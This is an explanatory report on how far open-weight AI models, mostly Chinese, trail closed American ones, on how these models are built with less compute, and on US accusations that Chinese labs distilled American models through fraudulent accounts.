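Another way to measure lag is by the length of the tasks that models can complete. The research group METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models were about 4.4 months behind. The task length that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74).

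If the length of tasks closed models can complete had doubled every 3.9 months, as it did for open models in Mozilla's fit, the same lag would have meant that closed models could handle tasks 2.2 times as long as open models could. The difference in what the models can do can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays constant. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction. It agrees with Epoch's four months partly by luck, since Epoch's figure would have been six months under the stricter rule.

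### Is the lag getting shorter?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three eras in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They did this because tests become too easy as models improve. They chose tests typical of each era and ran most of them on models from that era. They then scaled the scores on each test so that the best was 100, and averaged the results.

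In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 scored 39.9. Llama 3.1 405B became the first open model to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo's score in July 2024. The second era began with OpenAI's o1-preview, which DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 matched after 8.5 months. In the third era, which covers agents that carry out long tasks, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models need to catch up halves with each era.

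Three eras are not much evidence for a trend, and the result depends on which closed model the lag is measured from. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and an open model, GLM-5.2, took six months to beat it. By that measure, the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, a drop of less than half.

The closed labs also sped up, from a new frontier model every 120 days in the second era to one every 51 days in the third, according to Cloutier and colleagues. At those rates, they would have released about two models in the 8.5 months DeepSeek needed to catch up, and almost three in the 4.8 months Moonshot needed. So when Moonshot matched the closed model that started the third era, more newer closed models were already out than when DeepSeek caught up in the second.

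By contrast, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The analysis sets thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. It had about 110 usable pairs of crossings. Because the method uses every threshold that an open model crosses, it avoids having to choose one closed model to represent an era. However, it relies on guesses about models that nobody ran on a given test, and many of its scores from 2023 and 2024 came from the models' own developers.

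### Public and private tests

The same analysis found open models roughly four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Public test questions and answers are on the internet, so they can end up in a model's training data. Even if a developer removes them, it can still train for the test by building many similar exercises. Secret questions can't easily end up in training data or be imitated. Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. It thinks developers of open models may be optimising more aggressively for public benchmarks, so it expects its own four-month estimate to be too low.

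Private tests also have weaknesses, some of which make open models look worse than they are. To keep the questions secret, testers often avoid the Chinese developer's API and rent the model from another host, where a faulty setup can lower the score. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a private maths test, and the makers of ARC-AGI have to send their questions through closed labs' APIs to test those labs' models. Both could help closed models. These problems probably don't explain a difference of about four months across eight tests, but the private figure could be somewhat too high.

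The measured lag can vary by test, even for the same pair of models. On the Progress Index, DeepSeek-R1 reached the level of o1-preview after 130 days. On SemiAnalysis' tests, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to reach that level, with an updated version of R1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine learning problems, and found that no open model had matched o1's advance after 11 months. Open models had also taken more than a year to match GPT-4 on that test.

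### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight?

Estimates of the gap differ most for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. In DeepSeek's published results, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then around two months old. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, ran its own tests and found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

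CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results. They cover five subjects, and two of the tests are closed to the public: PortBench, in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, and part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (maths) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
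| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (coding, private) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, semi-private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |

V4 Pro is about as good as Opus 4.6 on the first three tests, but trails it by 16 and 17 points on the two closed ones. It also did poorly on a hacking test. CAISI combined the results using item response theory, the method behind the ECI, and gave each subject equal weight. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so Opus 4.6's odds were about three times V4 Pro's, and GPT-5.5's were more than 12 times V4 Pro's.

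CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, since bad settings can make a model look weaker than it is, and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but it chose the tests in advance, which left it little room to favour American models afterwards. The equal weighting of subjects matters more than this possible bias, because abstract puzzles counted as much as maths, where V4 Pro almost tied with the best model. A user who mostly needs maths or science would find V4 Pro much less than eight months behind.

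DeepSeek's claim also had some outside support. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, found V4 Pro just 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, at the level of Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the date at which closed models reached that level depends on the index. On Epoch's ECI, Sonnet 4.6 scored 152.6 when it came out in February 2026, but Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 the previous November. By that measure, an open model as good as Sonnet 4.6 would have been about five months behind in April.

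The eight-month estimate is better evidence of how V4 Pro handles unfamiliar problems, because no one could prepare a model for PortBench. The two-month estimates show its performance on familiar kinds of test. The lag also varies by subject. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, a skill that coding and maths tests do not measure.

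### Points are not months

The gap in points can grow while the gap in months stays the same, and vice versa. When a company releases a better closed model, the gap in points grows the same day. The release doesn't affect the gap in months, which depends only on when closed models first reached the level of the best open one. If closed models then stop improving for a while, the gap in months keeps growing and the gap in points stays the same.

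According to Artificial Analysis, the best open models were six points behind GPT-5.5 on the Intelligence Index in late April 2026. Mozilla found a three-point gap at the start of September. When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched on 23 October, it scored 55, also three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Willison noted that no open or soon-to-be-open model had ever scored so well against the frontier. Kimi was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

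Six weeks later, EconoTimes reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. By then, the index had switched to version 5, which has harder tests, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2. By Raschka's measure, the lag grew by only 29 days between the release of Kimi's weights and early December.

In early 2026, the average gap was eight ECI points, which Epoch estimated as four months, or six under the strict rule. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were separated by about the same number of points, but OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart. Epoch's estimates are shorter than that interval because other companies had raised the closed frontier between the two releases and because Epoch counts near-misses as catching up.

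### Test scores and real work

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and still pays for closed models, thinks the balance between open and closed models depends on which tasks are worth paying for. In his view, the price of a task falls steeply once an open model can do it. By then, the best closed models can do something more valuable that open models cannot, so open developers remain in what he calls "perpetual catch-up".

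He also thinks that benchmarks miss part of the gap. Weijin Research's *Open-source AI Models May Slip Down the Rankings* summarises his view as being that open models have not fallen behind in any way that is easy to measure, but are increasingly unlikely to match the closed labs in every respect. SemiAnalysis's experience fits this view. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, yet the firm's staff still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attributed this to Anthropic's better products, such as its coding tool Claude Code, and to the limits of benchmarks as a stand-in for real tasks. Better products have little to do with a model's weights, so the staff's preference can't be attributed entirely to a gap in capability.

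Independent tests are the strongest evidence against Lambert's argument. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted that, in Moonshot's own results from 35 tests, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. A company can pick tests that favor its model, but outside testers ranked Kimi K3 similarly. Lambert himself reported in Interconnects that it was second on Vals AI's index and third on Artificial Analysis' index, behind only Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. It was first in Frontend Code Arena, where developers vote on websites without knowing which model built them.

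These results show that Kimi K3's scores were not mostly Moonshot's marketing. They are weaker evidence about work that takes days, involves long documents or has no clear right answer. Mozilla found that closed models led most clearly in professional work such as reports and analyses, where Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3. On the usual Elo scale, Fable's work would win about 63% of direct comparisons. In a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%.

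Lambert's view is hard to test because any task that researchers learn to measure becomes a benchmark that developers can train for. Still, results from new and private tests mostly support him. Open models do worst on problems their developers had no chance to train for, and a company's own work is usually more like those problems than like a public benchmark.

### Unreleased models

Every estimate of the lag starts from the day the public could use a closed model, but its developer had it earlier. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also consider a scenario in which Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Fable 5 came out. If Mythos was already as capable as Fable 5 at that point, Anthropic had reached Ergo's level about 289 days before Amazon published Ergo's weights, rather than 175.

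Amazon must also have had Ergo for some time before releasing it, and Chinese developers delay releases too. MiniMax, for example, withheld the weights of M4 for safety tests. Only the difference between the two delays adds to the lag. Outsiders rarely know either delay, so they can't confidently correct the public figures.

Epoch AI notes that the leading labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and outsiders cannot test these models or score them on any index. Raschka gives the same warning about his figures. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were selling by 93 days, and it probably trailed the best models they had built by longer.

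## How the models are built with less computing power

Chinese developers train their models on fewer and weaker chips than the leading American companies. After the US restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips in October 2022, Nvidia introduced the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower connections between chips (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The US government stopped sales of the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was much slower at the arithmetic that training requires. By January 2026, Nvidia was selling the stronger H200 in China, according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026).

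Chinese startups also have far less money to spend on computing. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI projected that this would rise to $9 billion in 2025. According to their share listing documents, Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025, and MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September. OpenAI's 2024 spending was about 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's.

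### Mixture of experts

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, 93 of them in Kimi K3. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, many small feed-forward networks, called experts, replace the single large one. A router sends each token to a few of them.

Inside the model, a token is a list of numbers. In Kimi K3 the list has 7,168 numbers. The router combines them with a set of learned weights for each expert, which gives one score per expert, and selects the experts with the highest scores. K3 has 896 experts in a layer and selects 16, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Two more experts, called shared experts, process every token. In simplified form, the result for a token x is

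output = shared experts(x) + p₁E₁(x) + p₂E₂(x) + … + p₁₆E₁₆(x)

where E₁ to E₁₆ are the selected experts and the p values are weights based on their scores. The next layer has its own router and experts. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts in advance, because training adjusts the routers and the experts together.

The amount of calculation per token depends mainly on the active parameters, which are a small share of the total:

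| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

In small-scale experiments for its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot kept the number of active experts at eight and varied the total. To reach the same level of accuracy, a model with 64 experts needed 1.69 times as much computation as one with 384. A model with 256 experts, the number in DeepSeek-V3, needed only 1.15 times as much. Adding experts therefore brings smaller and smaller gains, and all of them have to be in memory even though few work at any moment. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running K3 on systems with at least 64 accelerators.

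Routers also tend to overuse some experts, which overloads the chips that hold them while other chips sit idle. Developers used to add a penalty for uneven use during training, but the penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek-V3 instead adds an adjustment to each expert's router score, and raises or lowers it by a fixed step when the expert gets too few or too many tokens. Moonshot refined this for K3 by using the scores of a whole batch of tokens to calculate the adjustment each expert needs to receive its fair share, which is 16/896, or 1.8%, of the tokens.

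Slow connections between chips are a particular problem for this design, because a token's experts may be on many different machines. K3 halves the traffic by compressing each token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the experts. The idea comes from the American company Nvidia, whose researchers described it in *LatentMoE* (2026) and used the savings to increase the number of experts.

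### Attention on long texts

Attention lets each token draw on earlier ones. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and averages their values, giving the best matches the most weight. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. In a text of a million tokens, each attention head makes about 500 billion comparisons, and every layer has dozens of heads. The model also has to store the keys and values of the whole text. These computing and memory requirements have become more important because AI agents that work for hours produce very long texts.

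DeepSeek introduced latent attention with its V2 model to save memory. The model stores one compressed list of numbers per token, from which it can reconstruct the full keys and values. In Z.ai's technical report *GLM-5* (2026), this list has 576 numbers per layer, compared with 2,048 for a common alternative. But the method needs more arithmetic when the model generates its answer, so Z.ai cut the number of attention heads by a third.

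Latent attention still compares each token with all earlier ones. DeepSeek's sparse attention, introduced with V3.2-Exp in 2025, avoids most of that work. A small component called an indexer quickly scores the earlier tokens, and the full attention calculation uses only the highest-scoring ones. Z.ai reports that this reduces attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts.

A developer can add sparse attention to a model it has already trained. Z.ai did so for GLM-5 with a short warm-up and 20 billion more tokens of training, less than a thousandth of the model's training data. On four tests with texts of 128,000 tokens, the converted model matched the original on one, scored higher on two and fell from 66.3 to 63.0 on the fourth, so Z.ai's description of the method as lossless is slightly too strong.

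DeepSeek reduced computation and memory use further with V4. Some of its layers merge the stored entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, then apply sparse attention to the merged entries. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and apply attention to all the merged entries. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that with a context of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the attention memory that V3.2 needed, even though it has more active parameters. For the smaller V4 Flash, the estimates are 10% and 7%.

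Moonshot chose a different approach. Its Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) keeps a memory of fixed size, a table of numbers S, instead of a list that grows with the text. When a new token arrives with key k and value v, the model updates the table in two steps:

S′ = S, with each row reduced by its own decay factor

S_new = S′ + β × k × (v − S′ᵀk)ᵀ

The first step lets old information fade. In the second step, S′ᵀk is the value the memory already returns for the key k. The model stores only the difference between the new value and this one, scaled by a number β between 0 and 1. The work per token is the same for any length of text, so the total work grows in proportion to the length rather than its square.

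A table of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a million tokens, so K3 combines 69 KDA layers with 24 layers that use a version of latent attention, a ratio of roughly three to one. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) reports that this ratio worked best for a given amount of computation in Moonshot's earlier experiments, although one to one was close behind. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses the same ratio with a related method.

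Z.ai also tested linear attention, the family of methods that includes KDA, and decided against it. When it converted half the layers of a 9-billion-parameter model, the model got worse at finding details in long texts. The best converted version lost more than seven points on one code-retrieval test. But Z.ai converted a finished model, whereas Moonshot trained K3 with KDA from the start, so the result doesn't show that Moonshot made the wrong choice.

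In an earlier version of KDA, some intermediate numbers could grow too large for the chips' fast low-precision arithmetic, so part of the calculation had to run on slower units. Moonshot then limited how quickly the memory can fade at each step. Diogenes and Oratis explain in *Kimi K3* that this keeps the numbers below e⁸⁰, which the fast format can represent.

### Muon and low precision

The optimiser is the algorithm that sets how the weights change after each batch of training text. The standard optimiser, AdamW, scales the change to each weight separately. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. In Moonshot's experiments, models trained with Muon learned substantially more from the same data and computation than models trained with AdamW.

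However, Muon was unstable in large models. In one of Moonshot's trial runs, the scores inside the attention layers rose above 1,000, a level that often disrupts training. Moonshot added a rule that shrinks the relevant weights whenever a score exceeds 100, and then trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in errors. Avoiding failed runs matters for a company with few chips, because a failure can waste weeks of computing time.

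Developers also save memory by storing each weight in fewer bits. Most of K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up four bits each, so together they need about 1,400 gigabytes. That is slightly less than GLM-5 needs at 16 bits, although K3 has almost four times as many weights. To limit the loss of accuracy, Moonshot simulated the rounding during post-training so the model could adjust. DeepSeek did the same for V4's experts. Current chips do not run DeepSeek's mix of four-bit weights and eight-bit inputs any faster than eight-bit arithmetic, so for now the mix mainly saves memory. DeepSeek expects future chips to run it up to a third more efficiently.

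### Estimating the training compute

A simple rule gives a good estimate of how much computation a training run needs:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

To predict each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition for each active weight. Calculating how to correct the weights takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per active weight.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. It then built K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, according to its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The total is therefore about 30 trillion tokens, and the estimate is

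6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI lists the same figure. The same rule gives these estimates for other models:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
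| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Epoch estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 11 times as many as Kimi K2.5. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored within two ECI points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Epoch marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size or the amount of training data. The comparison with GPT-4 is somewhat more certain. Kimi K2.5 used little more than a quarter of GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and scored 22 points higher than the original 2023 version.

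Computing power does not explain why Chinese open models were ahead of American ones. According to Epoch, training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and training the version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B released eleven days earlier took 4.8 × 10²⁴. The Qwen model scored five points higher on the ECI, although the two models' confidence intervals overlap.

These models are also trained on far more data for their size than older ones. Kimi K2.5 was trained on more than 900 tokens per active parameter. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a fixed training budget for conventional models. Training a small network for longer takes more computing power at the start, but the model then needs less to serve each user. Epoch AI found that the ratio in open-weight models had grown 3.1 times a year since 2022. Good text is limited, so Moonshot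 used a model to rewrite some of it in different styles. In one test, a model trained once on ten rewritten versions of a text answered 28.9% of factual questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for one trained ten times on the original.

Kimi K3 was a much larger project than K2.5, with each token taking about three times as much computation. If Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens again, the training run took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the estimate for GPT-4. Moonshot reports in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the new design and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation into capability. This figure comes from Moonshot's own experiments and does not show how much each change contributed.

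### More work after the first training run

Developers put a growing share of their effort into post-training, especially reinforcement learning. The model tries a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, compares each attempt's grade with the average grade for attempts at the same task, so it doesn't need the second large model that older methods used to predict how well an attempt should go.

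DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 for areas such as maths, coding and agentic work. It then combined them by having one final model write answers and learn from the specialists' evaluations of its text. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot did something similar with K3, using nine of its own specialist models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort.

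Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much post-training can improve a model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training compute, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. It scored 11 points higher than K3 on the Intelligence Index, and the score on Moonshot's private test of long coding tasks rose from 56% to 61%.

Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently because much of the time goes into generating attempts, and a few slow attempts can leave other chips idle. Z.ai reduced this idle time when training GLM-5 by running generation and training separately. Agents also need environments to practise in, and Moonshot created 51.2 million isolated virtual computers while training and testing K3. The formula for training compute leaves out all of this work, so it becomes less complete as post-training grows.

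### How methods pass between labs

A lab that publishes a detailed technical report saves its competitors some of their own experiments. Kimi K2 has the same number of layers as DeepSeek-V3, the same kind of attention and the same number of active experts per token. Moonshot changed the rest after its own tests, with half as many attention heads and 50% more experts. Many other methods have spread in the same way:

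| Method | Published by | Later used in |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | DeepSeek | Kimi K2, GLM-5, Kimi K3 |
| Sparse attention | DeepSeek | GLM-5 |
| Balancing experts through their scores | DeepSeek | Kimi K3, in a refined form |
| Muon for large models | Moonshot, building on earlier research | GLM-5, DeepSeek V4 |
| Compressing tokens before the experts | Nvidia | Kimi K3 |

Labs often have to adapt the methods they borrow. When Z.ai combined latent attention with Muon, its test model's score on a coding benchmark fell from 38.5 to 33.5. Z.ai recovered most of the loss by applying Muon to each attention head separately. Five months later, Moonshot also used a per-head version of Muon in K3.

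American developers can use the published methods too. Arcee, an American startup, trained its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large with sparse experts and Muon, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). An efficient design therefore gives a lab only a temporary advantage. Data and post-training are harder to copy, because labs describe them in reports but don't release most of the material. Moonshot did release some software along with K3's weights, including its attention code, its code for distributing experts across chips and the system that runs its virtual computers.

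### Huawei and other Chinese chips

Developers have published much more about running models on Chinese chips than about training the largest models on them. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp worked on Huawei and Cambricon chips the day it was released. Z.ai adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend. This lets a Chinese company offer the models to customers without using Nvidia's hardware, but it doesn't show which chips were used to train them.

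Chinese developers have trained some models on Chinese chips. Baidu used more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun P800 chips for Qianfan-VL, a family of models that process images and text. Ant Group reported that optimising training on Chinese chips brought performance close to the H800's and cut the cost of training on a trillion tokens by about 20%. Hugging Face lists Z.ai's image model GLM-Image and China Telecom's TeleChat3 as trained entirely on Chinese chips. In July 2026, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) described post-training the full DeepSeek V4 models on a large Huawei system.

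None of these examples shows the initial training of a model that led the open-weight rankings. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia H800s, according to the company's description, reproduced in Glenn Lockwood's *Kimi K2.5*. The US government had stopped sales of that chip to China more than two years before the model came out.

Efficient models haven't ended the shortage of chips. Hugging Face mentioned reports in January 2026 that Z.ai was restricting use of its service because it lacked computing power. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers after it launched K3 in July.

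### What DeepSeek's cost figures leave out

The belief that Chinese models cost very little to build comes largely from DeepSeek. In its technical report on V3, the company calculated a training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million H800 GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

The figure is credible for what it covers. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip would then have averaged about a third of the H800's peak 16-bit speed. That is near the top of the 15% to 35% range that Denain and Wu assume for such runs, and DeepSeek did much of the work in faster eight-bit arithmetic.

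But the figure covers only the final training of V3. DeepSeek stated in the same report that it had left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, data and the price of the chips. In 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3's base model into R1 at $294,000, not counting the cost of the base model.

Final training runs are a small part of what AI companies spend on computing for research. Denain and Wu estimate their share at 10% for OpenAI, 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax. The rest goes to experiments, artificial training data and models that are never released. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, the cost of V3's final run would imply total computing spending of $25 million to $58 million. That would be at most about 1% of what OpenAI spent in 2024, although OpenAI was developing many more products.

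Later models cost more, but not vastly more. Kimi K2.5's 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations would cost between about $7 million and $33 million at the prices and chip speeds that Denain and Wu assume.

Companies that follow others can also avoid some failed experiments by reading published research, studying what a leading model does and, in some cases, training on its outputs. If this saved them a lot of research, final training runs should make up a larger share of their spending than of OpenAI's. Z.ai's share is about the same as OpenAI's. MiniMax's is larger, but it would be only about 12% without its Hailuo video models.

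## Training on the outputs of American models

American AI companies and the US government accuse Chinese labs of building their models partly by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Several labs very probably did this, but it is harder to establish how much it helped them. The available estimates suggest that distillation saved them a good deal of computing power, but that these savings alone don't explain their models' performance.

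### Teachers and students

In distillation, a weaker model (the student) trains on the answers of a stronger model (the teacher), which makes it more likely to write similar answers. The student never receives the teacher's weights. It can also train on the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, or the teacher can grade the student's own attempts, and the grades serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

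The original method, from 2015, uses more information than an answer contains. For each token, the teacher gives every possible next token a probability, p, and the student gives it another, q. The two kinds of training minimise different quantities:

original distillation: loss = −Σ p(v) × log q(v), summed over every possible token v

training on outputs: loss = −log q(y), where y is the token the teacher wrote

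If the teacher gives one word a probability of 70% and another 30%, the original method teaches the student both numbers at once. A student that sees only the finished text needs many examples to learn the same proportions. Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that closed models' APIs don't provide all the probabilities, so outsiders can only train on outputs. He thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for this practice.

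Most distillation is uncontroversial. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the technique as widely used and legitimate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an American industry group, calls distillation "adversarial" when the provider has not permitted it. Providers' terms have long banned customers from using outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to Interconnects, American academics and open-model developers used to worry about breaking these terms, but no provider took action against the smaller groups.

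### The accusations of February 2026

OpenAI began raising concerns about DeepSeek privately shortly after the release of R1, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, it sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work. OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees getting around its access restrictions, and that they had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appeared in The News.

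Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Lab | Exchanges | What the lab was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
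| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of software tools |

Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic detected its activity. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The huge number of repetitive prompts aimed at a few skills is better evidence of distillation than this switch, because many ordinary customers also move to a new model on its first day.

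Anthropic's account is detailed, but the company published no logs that would let outsiders check it. Anthropic also competes with these labs and supports export controls on chips. It argued in the same post that the labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models and was therefore not evidence that the controls had failed.

### Alibaba and Kimi K3

In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

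In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling its models. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, more than it had attributed to the other three labs combined. The accusation weakened an earlier argument by the blog Interconnected (no relation to Interconnects) that distillation was mainly a shortcut for independent startups. The blog had reasoned that labs inside large technology companies have less need to distil because they can train on data from their parent companies' other businesses.

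On 22 July, about a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Kratsios wrote on X that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 and had an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models. He also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

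Kratsios' post was more specific than his April memo, but he gave no data comparable to Anthropic's counts. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations. But those innovations don't rule out distillation, because a lab can design a new attention mechanism and still train its model on another company's outputs.

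The release dates are a better reason to doubt that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, only five or six weeks before Moonshot launched K3. In its analysis of distillation, Epoch AI assumes that a large training run takes about three months. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable's outputs late in post-training, but probably not for most of K3's training. It could have been collecting outputs from older Claude models for much longer, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

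### China's reply and Washington's next steps

On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, China's Commerce Ministry responded to senior American officials' threats of investigations and sanctions. In the English wording of Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry accused the United States of "double standards" and "AI hegemony" and promised "all necessary measures" if the United States harmed China's interests.

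According to Xinhua's *商务部回应美宣称拟对中国人工智能企业开展调查并实施制裁* (2026), the ministry argued that Chinese and American models were released too close together for distillation to explain the Chinese ones, some of which were already ahead in certain areas. This is a fair objection to the claim about Fable, but it has little bearing on data that labs collected from older models. The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it named none of them. It added that some large American multinationals considered distillation a common industry technique, and that nearly 200 American startups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

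The American government followed its threats with a public warning and a new chip rule. In September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and advised American companies on protecting their models. The Chinese ministry answered on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

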